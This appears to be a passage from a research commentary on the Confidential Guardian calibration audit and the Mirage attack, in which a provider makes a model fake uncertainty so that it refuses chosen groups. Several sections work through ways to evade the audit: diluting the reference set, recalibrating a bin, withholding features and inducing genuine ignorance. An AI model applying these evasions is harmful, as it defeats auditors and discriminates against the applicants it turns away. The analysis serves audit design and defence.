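The auditor also needs a new labelled sample for each new model from the same provider, because the provider knows the old examples after one audit. If the provider retrains every month, the auditor needs a new sample every month. Rabanser and colleagues note that gathering unseen data may cost the auditor more.

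Rabanser and colleagues suggest an easier version for quality assurance in less adversarial settings, such as some medical or government uses. In this version, the provider supplies the reference set and keeps it hidden from the auditor. The provider already has suitable data, and the protocol needs little change. However, the auditor has to trust that the data are representative, and a dishonest provider could leave out the people it targets. This version therefore offers little protection against Mirage, where the provider is the attacker.

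### Would a proof of training help?

Rabanser and colleagues turned to calibration instead of proofs of training partly because such proofs are slow. Tan, Gascón and colleagues say they are slow because existing protocols prove every step of training, so the provider's work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Even with faster proofs, the provider would still choose the training data. Luck and colleagues found that adding a proof of training does not fix the problem with audits on known data. The auditor would still have to draw a fresh sample after the provider commits to the model.

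Luck and colleagues mention a way to restrict the choice of data in privacy audits. Each person in the training set would sign their own record, and the provider would prove in zero knowledge that every record has a valid signature from a different person. This could prevent a lender from inventing or altering records, provided that the signature also covers the outcome of the loan. The lender could still decide whose records to include. They leave an efficient version, and a proof that it is secure, to future work.

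## Can a calibration check tell faked doubt from real doubt?

Mirage raised the expected calibration error on all five datasets. Rabanser and colleagues measured this error for each model before and after the attack, as well as the bin error at the attack's target confidence level.

| Dataset | ε | ECE without Mirage | ECE with Mirage | Error in the targeted bin, with Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
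| Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.0327 | 0.0910 | 0.3721 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | 0.5845 |
| UTKFace | 0.15 | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | 0.3287 |
| Credit | 0.20 | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | 0.1135 |
| Adult | 0.10 | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | 0.0916 |

The attack multiplied the ECE by two to three. The error in the targeted bin was two to four times larger than this raised ECE, which supports checking each bin separately, as the protocol does. A real auditor would have a harder task than this comparison suggests, because they would see only one model and would not know what its ECE would have been without an attack.

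### Side effects on other images

The rise in ECE on CIFAR-100 is too large to come from the willows alone, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. In a set of $N$ images, each image adds or subtracts at most $1/N$ in the sum for its bin. Moving one image to another bin changes two of these sums, so it changes the ECE by at most $2/N$. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses the same bound in a proof. The willows are 1% of the images, so they could have raised the ECE by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. If both ECE values come from the same 10,000 images, the fine-tuning must have changed the model's output on at least 480 other images.

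The willows probably added well under 0.02 to the ECE. The model is right on 92% of them and the target confidence is 0.19, so they should add about 1% of the 0.73 gap, or 0.007. The same calculation gives 0.030 for the Gaussian data, where the ECE rose by 0.058, and 0.007 for Credit, where it rose by 0.020. On UTKFace and Adult, the target region could account for most or all of the rise.

These side effects made the attack easier to detect, and a more careful provider might avoid them. The network with hand-built neurons leaves every output outside the box unchanged. An attack on the willows that did the same would probably have raised the ECE only from 0.066 to about 0.073, which no auditor would find remarkable. The bin check should still catch it, because an image model with 20 classes rarely has confidence as low as 0.19 without tampering, so the willows would make up most of their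 bin.

### A weaker attack is harder to detect

The provider can also make the attack less visible by raising ε, which leaves the correct class further ahead of the others. Rabanser and colleagues repeated the experiments with ε at 0.50 and 0.80. Each cell below gives the value at the main setting, then at 0.50 and 0.80. The overlap is between the confidence values inside and outside the target region.

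| Dataset | ECE | Error in the targeted bin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.091 → 0.059 → 0.042 | 0.372 → 0.224 → 0.107 | 0.02 → 0.13 → 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.182 → 0.128 → 0.068 | 0.585 → 0.157 → 0.122 | 0.05 → 0.16 → 0.26 |
| UTKFace | 0.173 → 0.110 → 0.083 | 0.329 → 0.215 → 0.091 | 0.11 → 0.56 → 0.91 |
| Credit | 0.029 → 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.114 → 0.073 → 0.042 | 0.12 → 0.28 → 0.49 |
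| Adult | 0.023 → 0.020 → 0.016 | 0.092 → 0.063 → 0.049 | 0.19 → 0.26 → 0.54 |

At ε = 0.80, the ECE on CIFAR-100 is 0.0684, almost the same as the honest model's 0.0662. But the attack is also much less useful. The target confidence is now 0.81, so the provider needs a cutoff above that to refuse the willows, and would then refuse many other images too. The overlap has grown from 0.05 to 0.26.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an attack that cleanly separates the provider's targets from everyone else is also easy to detect. They found that ε between 0.1 and 0.2 works well for the provider, but calibration errors are also largest in that range.

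The trade-off arises partly because a high ε sets a target confidence that is no longer falsely low. On Adult, ε = 0.50 gives a target of 0.75, and the model is right about 76% of the time in that region. On UTKFace, ε = 0.80 gives a target of 0.82, but the model is right only 62% of the time there, so the target is too high. The overlap of 0.91 shows that hardly any separation is left.

### Honest cases in the same bin

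On Credit, the model is right on 94% of the borrowers in the target region, and the target confidence is 0.60. The gap between accuracy and confidence for these borrowers should therefore be about 0.34, but the reported bin error is only 0.11. This is probably because the same bin includes other borrowers for whom the model's uncertainty is real, which lowers the bin's error.

Suppose a bin holds 600 borrowers, and the model's confidence is 0.60 for each. The provider has targeted 200 of them, and the model is right on 188 of these. It is right on 240 of the other 400, as a confidence of 0.60 implies. The accuracy in the bin is 428/600 = 0.713, so the bin error is 0.113, close to the figure for Credit. In general, if the rest of the bin is calibrated, the bin error is the gap between accuracy and confidence for the targeted people, times their share of the bin. With α = 0.05, a provider could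 pass with a gap of 0.5 if its targets made up a tenth of the bin.

The reference set can dilute the error further if it contains too few of the targeted people. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on every dataset except the Gaussian one. They removed a fraction ρ (rho) of the target region's examples from the reference set, with ρ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The higher ρ was, the less the attack stood out in the reliability diagrams. They give no error figures for this experiment, but the invented bin shows the effect:

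- With all 200 targeted borrowers in the reference set, the bin error is 0.113.
- With half of them removed, it is 0.068.
- With three quarters removed, it is 0.038, and the model passes at α = 0.05.
- With all of them removed, it is 0.

In the experiment, the attacked models remained slightly underconfident even at ρ = 1. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is because a network's outputs vary smoothly, so inputs just outside the target region also lose some confidence. An auditor should not rely on such traces, and the paper lists coverage of the target region as a requirement. But the auditor does not know which region the provider chose, and a random sample of applicants may include only a handful of people from a small group. Good coverage also does not help if the provider can prepare for the audit examples. Luck and colleagues certified a model as more than 99% accurate on an audit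 set, although it was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples.

A provider could even remove the bin error and keep the refusals. In the invented bin, raising the confidence of all 600 borrowers from 0.60 to 0.713, their actual accuracy, would bring the bin error to zero. All of them would still fall below a cutoff of 0.75 and be refused, including the 200 on whom the model is right 94% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues do not test this evasion. It works only where the targeted people share a bin with enough cases of real doubt. If the willows were alone in their bin, the same correction would raise their confidence back to 0.92 and undo the attack.

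Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a calibration bin. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) construct a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet gives every input a wrong probability. In their medical example, everyone in a group is given a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of the group do have it, but the cases are everyone in one half of the group and 20% of the other half.

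### Where should the auditor set α?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might set the limit on ECE between 0.01 and 0.03. Even at 0.03, three of their five honest models would fail (Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace), and two attacked models would pass (Credit at 0.0292 and Adult at 0.0234). A limit of 0.02 separates the honest models from the attacked ones on both Credit and Adult, but no single limit works for all five datasets, because the honest UTKFace model has more than twice the ECE of the attacked Credit model.

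The auditor must therefore set the limit for each task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend first measuring the usual error of temperature-scaled models. The auditor might then allow more error for complex data or rare classes, and less in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. This is sensible, but the auditor needs an honest model of the same task to measure, and cannot take the provider's word that a model is honest. A provider can also use the allowance for complex data to argue for a looser limit.

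The suggested range is for the ECE, but the protocol compares α with the error in each bin. A model's largest bin error is usually higher than its ECE, so that range would be much too strict for bins. The paper does not report the honest models' bin errors or a false-alarm rate (the share of honest models that would fail).

Chance alone can produce a sizeable bin error. Take a bin with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.5, from a perfectly calibrated model. On average 50 of them are right, but the standard error of the measured accuracy is

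$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05.$$

With α = 0.05, this bin would fail about 27% of the time, and with α = 0.03, almost half the time. A model has several bins and a single failure fails the audit, so the overall false-alarm rate would be higher still. With 400 predictions in the bin and α = 0.05, the rate for that bin falls to about 4%. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that noise also inflates the usual estimate of the ECE, so the estimate is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

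Some statistical tests allow for this noise. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes several that check whether a measured error is larger than a calibrated model would produce by chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents one test that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level for any sample size, and another that does so only for large samples. The first kind is often too cautious and can miss real miscalibration.

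A test for perfect calibration could not simply replace the bin check. Hardly any real model is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data nearly every honest model would fail. The audit needs to tolerate ordinary imperfection and also allow for noise. The noise allowance must be part of the condition the provider proves, because the auditor cannot check afterwards whether a failure came from a bin with only five people in it.

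Rabanser and colleagues want a failed audit to lead to an investigation, but the protocol gives the investigator little information. It does not reveal whether the model was underconfident, as Mirage would make it, or overconfident, as many honestly trained networks are. The provider could also prove the direction of the error, but this would reveal slightly more about the model.

### Calibrated ignorance

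A provider can deliberately make a model genuinely uncertain. The paper's abstract offers assurance that "abstention reflects genuine model uncertainty rather than malicious intent", but in this case it would reflect both. The experiments show a crude way to create such uncertainty, which is to set ε = 0. The attack then no longer favours the correct class, and the model learns to guess in the target region.

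| Dataset | Accuracy from pure guessing | Accuracy in target region, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 33.3% | 100.0% → 33.79% | 97.62% → 94.17% | 0.0327 → 0.0399 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0% | 91.98% → 6.11% | 83.98% → 82.43% | 0.0662 → 0.0702 |
| UTKFace | 8.3% | 61.68% → 9.14% | 56.91% → 42.28% | 0.0671 → 0.0813 |
| Credit | 50.0% | 93.61% → 51.34% | 91.71% → 90.96% | 0.0094 → 0.0138 |
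| Adult | 50.0% | 76.32% → 50.84% | 85.02% → 78.13% | 0.0109 → 0.0155 |

Calibration looks almost normal because the low confidence is now justified. A model that guesses among 20 classes with 5% confidence is right about 5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues say an accuracy audit would easily catch this attack, which is true if the auditor measures accuracy by group. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on Credit, so an auditor who had never seen the original model would not notice. The provider loses the correct predictions, but it may not need them if it only wants to turn people away.

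A subtler way to make a model uncertain is to withhold information from it. Suppose 70% of the applicants in a group repay their loans, and the model is given only each applicant's group. It gives each of them a 70% chance of repaying, and 70% do repay, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the system requires at least a 75% chance to approve a loan, it refuses them all.

Suppose the group has 1,000 members. The 500 with a steady income repay 95% of the time, and the other 500 repay 45% of the time. A model that used income data would answer for the first 500 with a confidence of 0.95 and abstain only on the rest. The less-informed model is just as well calibrated, so Confidential Guardian would pass it, even though it refuses 475 people who would have repaid and whom the provider could have identified.

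Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that calibrated scores can still discriminate, using the example of a bank that wants to refuse black applicants. The bank bases its risk scores only on zip codes. If black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, and black and white applicants default equally often within each area, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can then use them to justify rejecting nearly all black applicants, including the creditworthy ones. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. They add that an inexperienced designer who leaves out important data can cause the same harm unintentionally. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) makes the same argument, and reports no evidence that any organisation had deliberately ignored relevant information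 in building risk scores.

A measure of accuracy that uses the predicted probabilities would tell the two loan models apart. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that any reasonable loss function can distinguish a model that always predicts the average from the best possible one, while calibration alone cannot. One such function, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a repaid loan, 0 for a default), so lower is better. The model that uses only the group scores 0.21, and the model that uses income scores about 0.148. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the difference the grouping loss, which is the part of the error that arises because people with different true probabilities get the same score.

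A high Brier score does not show by itself that a provider withheld information, since the outcomes may really be hard to predict. The auditor needs something to compare it with, and has several options:

- Abstention rates by group would show that the system refuses everyone in this group. They would not show whether it has a good reason.
- Accuracy by group would expose the attack with ε = 0, at least where the model performs no better than guessing. In the loan example it is 70%, which could pass for a hard group.
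- A better-informed model, which the auditor trains on all the data that a lender could reasonably use, would show that half of the group is easy to predict.

The first two comparisons can also mislead, because honest models produce different rates for groups whose risks differ. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of a violent offence for defendants in Broward County and applied the same threshold to everyone. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model flagged a larger share of black than of white defendants. They then blurred the scores of black defendants by averaging high and low risks. The two error rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than random. An auditor who insisted on equal error rates could therefore reward a provider for ignoring information.

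The comparison with a better-informed model is more useful, but it requires data that the auditor may not have. An easier step is to split each bin into subgroups and check calibration in each. In the loan example, the auditor would find that people with a steady income repay far more often than their score of 0.70 implies. The same split would expose the 200 targeted borrowers in the invented bin. It should add little computation to the proof, because the provider has to prove each inference only once. But it leaves fewer people in each subgroup, so noise becomes a problem again.

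The auditor also has to choose the right subgroups. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a commercially used method for multicalibration, which means calibration across many subgroups at once. It reports that many engineers struggled to define the groups worth protecting, so the method does not require them to. An auditor has even less information, because the provider keeps its target region secret. Few auditors would think to check, for example, applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a loan for home improvements.
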